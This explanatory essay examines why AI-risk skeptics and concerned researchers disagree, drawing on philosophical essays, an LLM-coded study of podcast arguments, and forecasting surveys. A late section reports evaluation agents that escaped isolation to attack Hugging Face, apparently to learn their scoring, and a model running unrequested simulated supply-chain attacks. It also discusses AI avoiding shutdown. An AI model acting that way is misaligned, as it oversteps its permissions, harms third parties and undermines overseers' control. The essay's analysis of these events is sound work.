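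In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith restates Hanson's accusation as an argument. On his version, worried people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or to create a future without value, but neither belief is true, so the extra fear must be arbitrary partiality. The argument depends on those beliefs being false, and Hanson supports this premise with two predictions. He expects companies to design AIs to think roughly as people do, so that they fit into human jobs, and he expects the law to restrain AIs as it restrains people.

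Carlsmith thinks these predictions are under-argued, because an AI that fits into the economy may still not share human values, and laws against killing people may stop working once AIs have most of the hard power. He adds that Yudkowsky and others who are very worried about AI don't object to AIs running on silicon, and are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs that can feel. He also argues that fear of difference isn't always prejudice, since it makes sense to worry about someone getting power if he differs from you in liking murder.

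Carlsmith's reply shows that Hanson has to be right about AI before he can attribute anyone's fear of it to partiality. If AIs are more likely than people to kill everyone, it is reasonable to fear them more. Carlsmith concedes that human values might change a lot even without AI, and he shares some of Hanson's discomfort about trying to control what future people will value.

Readers of the two essays suggested other sources of the disagreement, both of them beliefs about AI specifically. One pointed out that Hanson doesn't expect AIs to unite against humans, just as clever people have never banded together to defeat everyone else. Another thought that Hanson pictures AIs with values and beliefs of their own, while his opponents picture a mindless optimization process with no values to respect.

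Hanson compares creating AIs to settling the solar system, and says he sees no good reason to favour people on Earth over their descendants in space. This is partly a difference in values, since he objects less than most people would to being replaced by something different. But he writes that even if he were much more partial to humans, it would be too early for strong regulation, because the arguments for an imminent apocalypse require too many unlikely things to coincide. So by his own account, the factor he thinks best explains other people's opinions does not explain why he considers an early catastrophe implausible.

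### Distrust of nature and of intelligence

Carlsmith's own theory is mainly about people who worry about AI risk. *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024) describes a fundamental mistrust that he finds in AI safety thinking, particularly Yudkowsky's. An ordinary atheist thinks no benevolent God made the world, and a deep atheist also refuses to assume that anything else can be trusted to turn out well, including nature, parents, institutions and intelligence.

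Yudkowsky's reasoning is partly about probability. Shaking a box of sand is unlikely to make a sandcastle, because almost none of the ways sand can lie are castles. He thinks good futures are similarly rare among possible futures, so a process that isn't aiming at one will almost certainly miss. In his view, wishing otherwise repeats the theist's mistake.

On this view, intelligence likewise helps an agent get what it wants but cannot determine what it wants. A very intelligent machine whose makers gave it the wrong goals would pursue them very effectively. Carlsmith contrasts this with a form of moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants. If an agent can discover those truths by reasoning and be motivated by them, a clever enough AI might work out that it should stop making paperclips.

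The disagreement about whether reason leads to goodness is far older than AI, and asking people about aliens would be a good way to detect it without mentioning AI. A person who thinks reason leads to goodness should also expect intelligent aliens to agree with us about morality. That belief is only one step in the argument, though, because someone might think that reason reveals what is good without making anyone want it. Carlsmith observes that this version of moral realism offers much less comfort about AI.

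Yudkowsky's mistrust extends to other subjects. After his brother died at nineteen, he wrote angrily about the death and about a world that permits such things, in a passage Carlsmith quotes. He also lost trust in his parents when he rejected their religion, and he has criticised American drug regulation, housing policy and the government's response to Covid. Carlsmith thinks that many people in the rationalist community, which formed partly around Yudkowsky's writing, lost trust in society because it accepts ageing and death.

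Carlsmith finds the same anger in something Yudkowsky wrote at 17, so Yudkowsky's mistrust plausibly came before his opinion of AI and shaped it. But Yudkowsky is unusual, and his example can't show that mistrust explains why other people worry about AI.

Carlsmith finds Yudkowsky less compelling on the incompetence of institutions than on death, and he points out that a careful person can look at the evidence and decide that a parent or a government is fairly trustworthy. He also says that when he talks to people who aren't worried about AI, he briefly sees the world as they do, and a tension he hadn't noticed goes away. This is only one person's introspection, but it suggests that the difference is partly one of temperament, which ordinary arguments about AI would not change.

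In *Notes on deep atheism*, Michael Nielsen (2025) calls himself an "optimistic cosmist". He agrees that the universe as a whole looks indifferent, but is struck by how well it allows small creatures to make their surroundings friendly, through things like immune systems, courts and scientific theories. On Carlsmith's account, he should be fairly relaxed about AI, but he writes that the prospect of artificial superintelligence is testing his habitual optimism.

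Nielsen calls belief in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis a form of deep atheism. The hypothesis is roughly that civilisations tend to come across some technology that destroys them. Someone could therefore become a deep atheist by worrying about AI, in which case the belief about AI would influence the worldview rather than the reverse.

Hanson is an exception in the other direction, because his views are nearly as unsentimental as Yudkowsky's but he sees no case for strong action now. He thinks reason has had only a modest influence on how human values change, and he credits peace to incentives more than to kindness. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AIs will resemble us, how quickly one could take over, and how much it matters if something unlike us inherits the future, and these questions divide them more than mistrust of nature and intelligence does.

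### Whether AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, begin *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by saying that they mean to state a worldview rather than defend a proposition, which is unusual in an essay. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products, and both of these from adoption. Methods can improve quickly while adoption stays slow, because organisations have to rearrange their work around a new technology. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the jobs in them.

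Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects of AI to take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. They recommend making society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Much of their evidence comes from the history of other technologies, so this is a worldview in the full sense. Applying it to AI also requires assuming that AI resembles electricity in the relevant ways.

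*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, rejects that premise. In it, an American AI company uses its systems to automate its own research, and each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms delays the effects on the rest of the economy but has little influence on how capable the systems inside the company become.

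The two sides also disagree about how to think about the future. In a debate, Kokotajlo asked Kapoor for his own scenario of how events would unfold. Narayanan and Kapoor later answered that forecasting by scenario is meaningful only within the other side's worldview, and that they are concrete where they think they can be. This looks like a general disagreement about how much detail a forecast can usefully contain. One way to test that would be to ask Narayanan and Kapoor about a subject where scenarios are routine, such as military planning. If they consider a detailed scenario of a war over Taiwan useful, their objection is specific to scenarios about AI.

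In 2025 the two sides also published a joint statement of common ground. They agree that alignment is unsolved and that AI companies should be more transparent. More surprisingly, they agree that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds what they call strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon.

The disputants in effect ran an informal test on themselves when both sides supposed that strong AGI had arrived. If they differed mainly because one side trusts institutions and expects slow change whatever happens, they should still have disagreed under that assumption. Instead, they gave the same answer to the question that the essay and the scenario seem to disagree about most. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether and when strong AGI will arrive. General beliefs could still influence that, for example through how far each side trusts the extrapolation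 of a trend. The test was also likely to find agreement, because people writing a joint statement look for things they can all sign.

### Breaking arguments into premises

These are only a handful of writers, picked because they happened to write about the source of the disagreement. Koçak and colleagues' study of podcast guests covers many more people and is more systematic. It draws on nearly every episode of Lex Fridman's show from April 2018 to March 2026. Guests often talk for two or three hours, and Fridman asks many of them similar questions about AI.

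Language models did almost all of the work. They summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI, then listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. They sorted the premises into five types: facts about the present or past, forecasts, causal claims, definitions, and evaluations of what is good or bad. They also added premises that a guest had assumed but not stated. At each stage, DeepSeek and Claude worked independently, and a third model, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final decision.

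This produced 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones. The models paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except those from the same speaker, and checked whether one person could consistently hold both. They classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as inconsistent, then searched those pairs for the premises that conflicted. They labeled a conflict a root if it did not depend on any other, and derivative if it would disappear once the speakers settled another.

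LeCun and Yampolskiy show how this works. LeCun's conclusion is that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, and it rests on 15 premises. Yampolskiy's is that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, and it rests on eight. The models found seven conflicts between them, of which three were roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (a forecast)
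- whether good AIs could stop rogue ones before the damage became permanent (causal)
- whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance (factual)

The other four conflicts depended on the first root disagreement, which was over how gradually AI will improve. One of the four was over analogies. LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it for decades, while Yampolskiy compares a permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine. In the models' analysis, the two would no longer dispute these analogies if they agreed on the first question.

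A type of premise may produce many conflicts simply because people use it often, so Koçak and colleagues compared each type's share of the root conflicts with its share of all the premises in the same arguments. Of the 23 premises that LeCun and Yampolskiy use, 52% are factual, 30% causal and 13% forecasts, but each of these types supplies one of the three root conflicts. Facts therefore cause less of their disagreement than their frequency would suggest, and forecasts cause more. Averaged over all the pairs about existential risk, the results were as follows.

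| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional (the remainder) | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Guests disagree about what is good even less often than would be expected from the number of evaluative premises. But with the same method, evaluations made up about a third of all conflicts in arguments about AI companions and human relationships. This suggests that the models can find disagreements about values when they exist, although there were too few arguments about relationships to rule out chance.

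### How far to trust the coding

Two doctoral students checked part of the process by extracting arguments by hand from 30 of the summaries, then reviewing what the models had extracted from the same ones. In the November 2025 output, 11 of 109 arguments left at least one student only partly satisfied. After changes to the system, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, and neither found anything invented.

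This supports the lists of premises but not the table above. The students did not check which conflicts the models had marked as roots or how the models had classified them, and the percentages are based on those decisions. The students also worked from summaries the models had written, so they could not have noticed anything the summaries left out. The percentages may well be roughly right, but the evidence for them comes mostly from language models.

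In the models' analysis, pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises across all the topics and optimistic ones 5.47. The difference is statistically significant but small, which is some evidence that worried people don't rely on unusually long chains of reasoning. LeCun also used almost twice as many premises as Yampolskiy. How the premises fit together may matter more. According to the analysis, LeCun reaches his conclusion by three separate routes, while Yampolskiy's premises form a single nested argument. The skeptics' complaint about multiplying probabilities applies to nested arguments, whatever their length.

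### Where a worldview would appear

Koçak and colleagues say that explanations based on worldviews and moral foundations would not predict their results. That is fair for moral foundations, but not for worldviews in the sense of general beliefs about how the world works. Under the filter claim, a person's worldview affects which arguments about AI seem strong, so people with different worldviews would disagree about causes and forecasts. The study found this kind of disagreement, but it would have found the same if the guests disagreed only about AI.

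The coding can't separate these possibilities because it doesn't record whether each premise is about AI or about the world in general. "Making AI more capable makes it more controllable" and "competition prevents any one firm from staying ahead" would both count as causal, though the second applies to any industry.

For LeCun and Yampolskiy, a reader can do the sorting by hand. Eight of their 23 premises do not mention AI, but two of those are about verifying or controlling self-modifying software, which here comes to the same thing. That leaves six general ones:

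- engineers made turbojets safe by refining them over decades
- countries avoid using biological weapons
- new technologies have always led to countermeasures
- perpetual motion is impossible
- existential risks allow no second chance
- nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely

The models classified all six as factual, the type that causes the fewest conflicts relative to how often it appears. A person can also believe all six at once. LeCun can agree that perpetual motion is impossible, and Yampolskiy can agree that jet engines got safer, but they disagree about which of these facts is a good guide to AI.

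The general beliefs that the speakers state do not divide them, at least in this pair. They may still differ in something neither states, such as how readily each relies on past patterns to judge a new case. That would be a difference in worldview, but it would not appear in a list of their premises.

Distrust of theory is another possible deeper difference that the coding captures poorly. The investor Marc Andreessen argued on the podcast that the case for existential risk makes no testable predictions, that such claims are closer to religion than to science, and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. Several skeptics in the 2023 project expressed the same general attitude to evidence. The models labelled his premises as a fact, a definition and an evaluation respectively, so no single row of the table contains the attitude.

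Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as a good reason to believe something. When they reviewed a few conflicts that the models had failed to classify properly, they classified as evaluative any disputes about whether a method or piece of evidence is valid. Some of the 11% of roots in the evaluative row may therefore be about evidence, which would make moral values an even smaller part of the dispute than the table suggests.

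The researchers summarise the whole debate about existential risk as design against emergence. Optimists tend to regard AI as an artefact whose makers can anticipate what it will do, and pessimists as a process whose abilities and failures go beyond human foresight. In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, the wording was design against emergence in complex systems, which would make the root of the dispute a general belief that also applies to economies, ecosystems and power grids. The current version limits the contrast to AI. The researchers arrived at the summary by using their own understanding to group the models' lists of arguments, and they did not test whether guests who expect surprises from AI also expect them from other complicated things. The most common arguments on each side were about AI itself. Fourteen of the pessimistic arguments concerned the danger of a misaligned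 superintelligence with no place for humans in its goals, and ten of the optimistic ones were that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term.

### Stated reasons and real ones

The reasons people give for an opinion may not be the ones that convinced them. One way to check is to take a reason away and see whether the opinion changes. Hanson has described evidence that could take away one of his. He told AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, that living things and industries improve through many small steps and that intelligence probably does too, so he doubts that one AI could suddenly leap ahead of the rest. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, his view of intelligence could change if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence that human brains differ from those of other primates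 in some important part of their architecture.

None of that evidence would come from AI. If someone showed Hanson convincing examples of such innovations and he became more worried about a sudden takeover, then his general belief about progress does support his opinion of AI. If he accepted the examples and his opinion stayed the same, it must rest on something else. LeCun could take the same test with technologies that never produced a countermeasure, and Narayanan and Kapoor could take it with technologies that spread through the economy in a few years.

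## Whether events since 2023 have moved the two camps

Skeptics and concerned researchers have watched the same three years of AI progress since the 2023 project ended. Those years provide an unplanned test of why they disagree, although nobody measured their worldviews beforehand. If the two wider camps differ mainly over facts about AI, surprising developments should bring their estimates closer together, whereas a gap that comes mainly from worldview should persist or widen because each camp would interpret those developments differently.

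Events since 2023 would most likely move the two camps part of the way toward each other, which fits both explanations of their disagreement. Suppose a skeptic gives very capable AI a 40% chance of arriving this century and catastrophe a 0.5% chance if it does, for a total risk of 0.2%. A concerned person gives 90% and 25%, for a total of 22.5%. Rapid progress then persuades the skeptic that 90% was right. The skeptic's total rises to 0.45%, and the concerned estimate is now 50 times as high instead of about 112 times. The remaining gap might come from an unsettled fact about AI, such as how hard alignment is, or from a general confidence that people cope with danger. Agreement about when AI will arrive is compatible with either, so timelines and risk estimates need separate treatment.

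Rosenberg and colleagues had also asked the 2023 participants what their risk estimates would be if AI passed certain milestones by 2030. If AI passed the coding milestone, which both groups thought more likely than not, the median estimates would be 25% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the skeptics. If AI solved novel mathematical problems, they would be 20% and 0.12%. The groups had started the project at 25% and 0.10%, so both expected progress in these skills to leave their disagreement about the risk almost unchanged.

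### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. For AI, it gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
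| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. How much this counts against the superforecasters' ideas about AI depends on how independent the four results are. The experts gave each result between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But better language models contributed to all four, so someone who underestimated one was likely to underestimate the rest. Counted as a single surprise, the results favour the experts by perhaps 3 to 1.

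Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. Direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

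The superforecasters therefore expected less change than the specialists did in both fields. A general belief that the world changes slowly would produce this pattern, and would have made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen and less accurate on AI. This modestly supports the worldview explanation. But the pattern could also arise if specialists in every field expect more from the technology they know best and superforecasters have no particular belief about change.

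Across all 38 questions, the groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than they would have by predicting either no change or a continuation of current trends, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Expecting little to change, as many of the 2023 skeptics did, worked well overall but led to poor forecasts on these AI benchmarks.

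Rosenberg and colleagues had wondered whether the camp that forecasts 2030 more accurately would deserve more trust about 2100. So far the tournament gives little reason to think so, because participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-range risks. Neither camp can therefore attribute the other's estimates to poor forecasting in general. But the accuracy score covers questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so the people who best predicted the AI results might still differ from the others in their views on AI risk.

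### Timelines have almost converged

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. In April and May 2026 the institute asked them about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

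According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

These medians imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 for the expert group and by 2047 for the superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed, while experts gave about 46%. The tournament had different participants and a different definition of AGI, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the superforecasters seem to have moved most of the way to the experts' view.

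The superforecasters now expect faster progress on software than the experts do. METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long each task takes a human expert. The median superforecaster expected an AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Both groups predicted that the best AI would manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had measured an Anthropic model called Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so these forecasts may also prove too low.

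A group's median can change because different people answer. To avoid this, the institute compared the answers that the same 264 experts and superforecasters gave nine months apart, and did the same for members of the public. Both groups predicted how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

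| Mean expected level of impact | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank by about half, because the superforecasters, who had lower expectations, moved further. We would expect this if they had been wrong about some facts and then learned them. It is hard to reconcile with a fixed commitment to slow change, though strong enough evidence can also lead people to revise a worldview. But 74% of the matched participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Some of those who fell may have interpreted the year's news differently, but people also give slightly different answers when asked the same question again.

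Other groups have moved the same way. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that AI researchers' median forecast for "high-level machine intelligence" moved 13 years earlier between surveys in 2022 and 2023. It adds that many skeptics now concede AGI could arrive within 20 years.

People with different worldviews can make similar forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the two groups forecast similar progress in an earlier LEAP survey on AI research, but panelists' written reasons disagreed deeply. Some thought a financial bubble explained the rush to build data centres. Others expected AI agents to let companies increase their revenue sharply without hiring. Unlike the belief about AI agents, the belief in a bubble is about how investors behave and could also apply to railways or housing.

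### Risk estimates may not have followed

The panel's next survey, in May and June 2026, asked about catastrophes in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Panelists answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

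| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A typical expert on the panel puts the risk this century five times higher under the fastest AI progress than under the slowest. At the end of the 2023 project, the concerned group's median estimate was about 170 times the skeptics'. If both groups responded to the pace of AI as this expert does, even complete disagreement about pace would account for only about a third of that gap on a logarithmic scale. The comparison is rough, because an existential catastrophe is a much narrower outcome than one that kills a tenth of humanity, but it suggests that agreement on timelines would leave most of the disagreement about risk in place.

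In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a catastrophe of this size a 12% chance by 2100, and superforecasters gave it about 2%. So even when the 2026 experts assumed rapid progress, they were less worried than the 2022 experts, who made no such assumption. This difference is more likely to come from the institute recruiting a different mix of experts than from the same people becoming less worried, since AI has advanced faster than expected since 2022.

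The institute's summary does not give the superforecasters' median estimate for this catastrophe, which would best show whether their risk estimates have risen along with their expectations of AI. It does give their median for a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster thought this likely, giving it a 70% chance, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public.

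The panelists' remaining disagreement is about what happens between a serious accident and a global catastrophe. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by giving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a disaster is to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Several skeptics had relied on the same expectation in 2023.

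Panelists in the survey also drew opposite conclusions from one event. Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model, and the institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds. Panelists who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later one argued that governments don't need to act when companies restrain themselves. They disagreed less about the model than about how governments behave, which looks like a difference in worldview. But the institute did not say whether the two groups also gave different estimates of the risk.

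On 12 June, soon after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both camps could cite this in their favor, because the government had intervened quickly but only after Anthropic had released the models.

The panel's experts are also a poor substitute for the concerned camp. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey from June and July 2026 in which the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and gave growth of 10% or more only a one-in-ten chance. The concerned participants in 2023 had thought much faster growth quite plausible, so on this subject the panel's experts seem closer to the skeptics, although the questions differed. Agreement between such experts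 and superforecasters therefore does not mean that the people most and least worried about AI have converged.

### The strongest crux from 2023

In the 2023 project, the question expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by the end of 2030 that AI can plan its own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The evaluator must find all three abilities for the answer to be yes, so an alarming incident alone is not enough.

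In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, by The Next Web (September 2026), reports that the model completed an attack nobody had requested in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model.

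Neither finding satisfies the crux as worded. Breaking into a company does not show that a system can copy itself, support itself and defeat a serious attempt to shut it down, and the British result comes from a simulation. Still, both findings make the 1% chance that the median skeptic gave to a positive answer by 2030 look too low, because that answer no longer seems to require anything very different from what AI systems already do.

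Even a positive answer might not alarm every skeptic. James, the only skeptic who doubted that these capabilities would be very dangerous, gave Rosenberg and colleagues several reasons in 2023. The capabilities might be present only weakly, and evaluators might find that a model could use them in the wild even though it never had. The model might harm nobody and be unable to improve itself. People would also probably respond by strengthening their safeguards. The Hugging Face agents did act outside their test and harm a real company, which weakens two of these reasons as general reassurance but leaves the others standing.

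The concerned participants had disagreed about whether a positive answer would be bad news. Riley, for example, expected it to improve the policy response but also to mean shorter timelines, and could not say which effect would be larger. A reader of the Hugging Face reports could reasonably conclude either that AI is more dangerous than it seemed or that investigators are good at exposing the danger.

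A near miss also doesn't commit participants to any particular change in their estimates. The project asked them how a positive answer would change those estimates, but not how much they would change if evaluators confirmed one ability out of three. People have to decide for themselves how much weight to give partial evidence, and that decision could depend heavily on their general attitude to theory. Someone who already accepts the argument for instrumental convergence may see the incident as an early instance of what it predicts, while someone who distrusts the argument may see a badly secured test.

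Another of the 2023 questions, closer to what happened, was whether developers would try by 2030 to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost them at least $10 million, after it showed "power-seeking behavior". The median concerned participant gave this a 30% chance and the median skeptic 5%. OpenAI moved to contain its agents, but whoever judges the question would have to decide whether containing them counts as disabling them, and whether trying to understand a scoring system counts as seeking power. The answer would not bring the groups much closer. If it were yes, the median estimates of existential catastrophe would be 30% in the concerned group and 0.2% among the skeptics.

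### Who has changed their mind in public

Public revisions are easiest to follow when they concern timelines. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks forecasters who have published more than one date for AGI. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two researchers behind *AI 2027*, moved to later dates during 2025 and then to earlier ones in 2026. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was the only person tracked who moved to an earlier date during 2025. Everyone tracked who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

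In August 2026 the *AI 2027* researchers revised their forecasts again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their dates moved slightly earlier, and they were somewhat more confident because they had better models and more evidence. Their original model used METR's measurements to forecast an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

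These forecasters have moved their dates for powerful AI both earlier and later, which is a good sign that they respond to facts. If their expectations came only from theory, a slower year should not have pushed those dates back. But a person can revise the date every few months without reconsidering whether powerful AI would be dangerous.

It is also suspicious that so many people moved together. They may all have reacted to the same news or to one another. The visualization's author admits to being partly influenced by others, saying that their revisions suggest how the author may soon revise, which is a reason to do so now.

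Rapid progress on benchmarks counts less against Narayanan and Kapoor than against the superforecasters who predicted slower progress, because *AI as Normal Technology* already allows for methods to improve quickly while organisations adopt them slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* researchers could therefore agree that the same METR chart is accurate and both see it as support for their views. Narayanan and Kapoor would find it harder to explain rapid adoption across the economy, and the *AI 2027* researchers would find it harder to explain a long period in which AI companies automated their own research without gaining much speed.

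### What a deliberate test would need

Rosenberg and colleagues have not published a second survey of the 22 people who took part in 2023. The participants appear under pseudonyms, so outsiders can't look up what Blake or Yael has said since. The LEAP survey closed on 7 July 2026, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so none of the panel's forecasts described here reflect the attack.

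The panel's questions also don't always measure a panelist's own opinion. The AGI question asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, so someone who thinks colleagues will be slow to admit it should give a later date than their own estimate of when AGI will arrive. Another question also asked panelists to predict the panel's views, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* found an error in how it had reported that question.

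A small pilot by METR and the institute comes closer to deliberately testing how people interpret the same evidence. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters considered the same hypothetical results about AI's ability to do AI research, then forecast how much progress would accelerate and how society would be affected (METR 2025). METR chose this approach because people disagree significantly about what such measurements imply. Since everyone was given the same results, participants had less to imagine than in the 2023 project. Eighteen people are too few to show whether differences in interpretation follow differences in worldview, and the researchers would have to measure worldview separately.

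More of the 2022 forecasts will resolve in 2030, but some will be informative only if the outcome is surprising. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' view of AI by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only about 1.09 to 1, which would give hardly anyone reason to change their mind.
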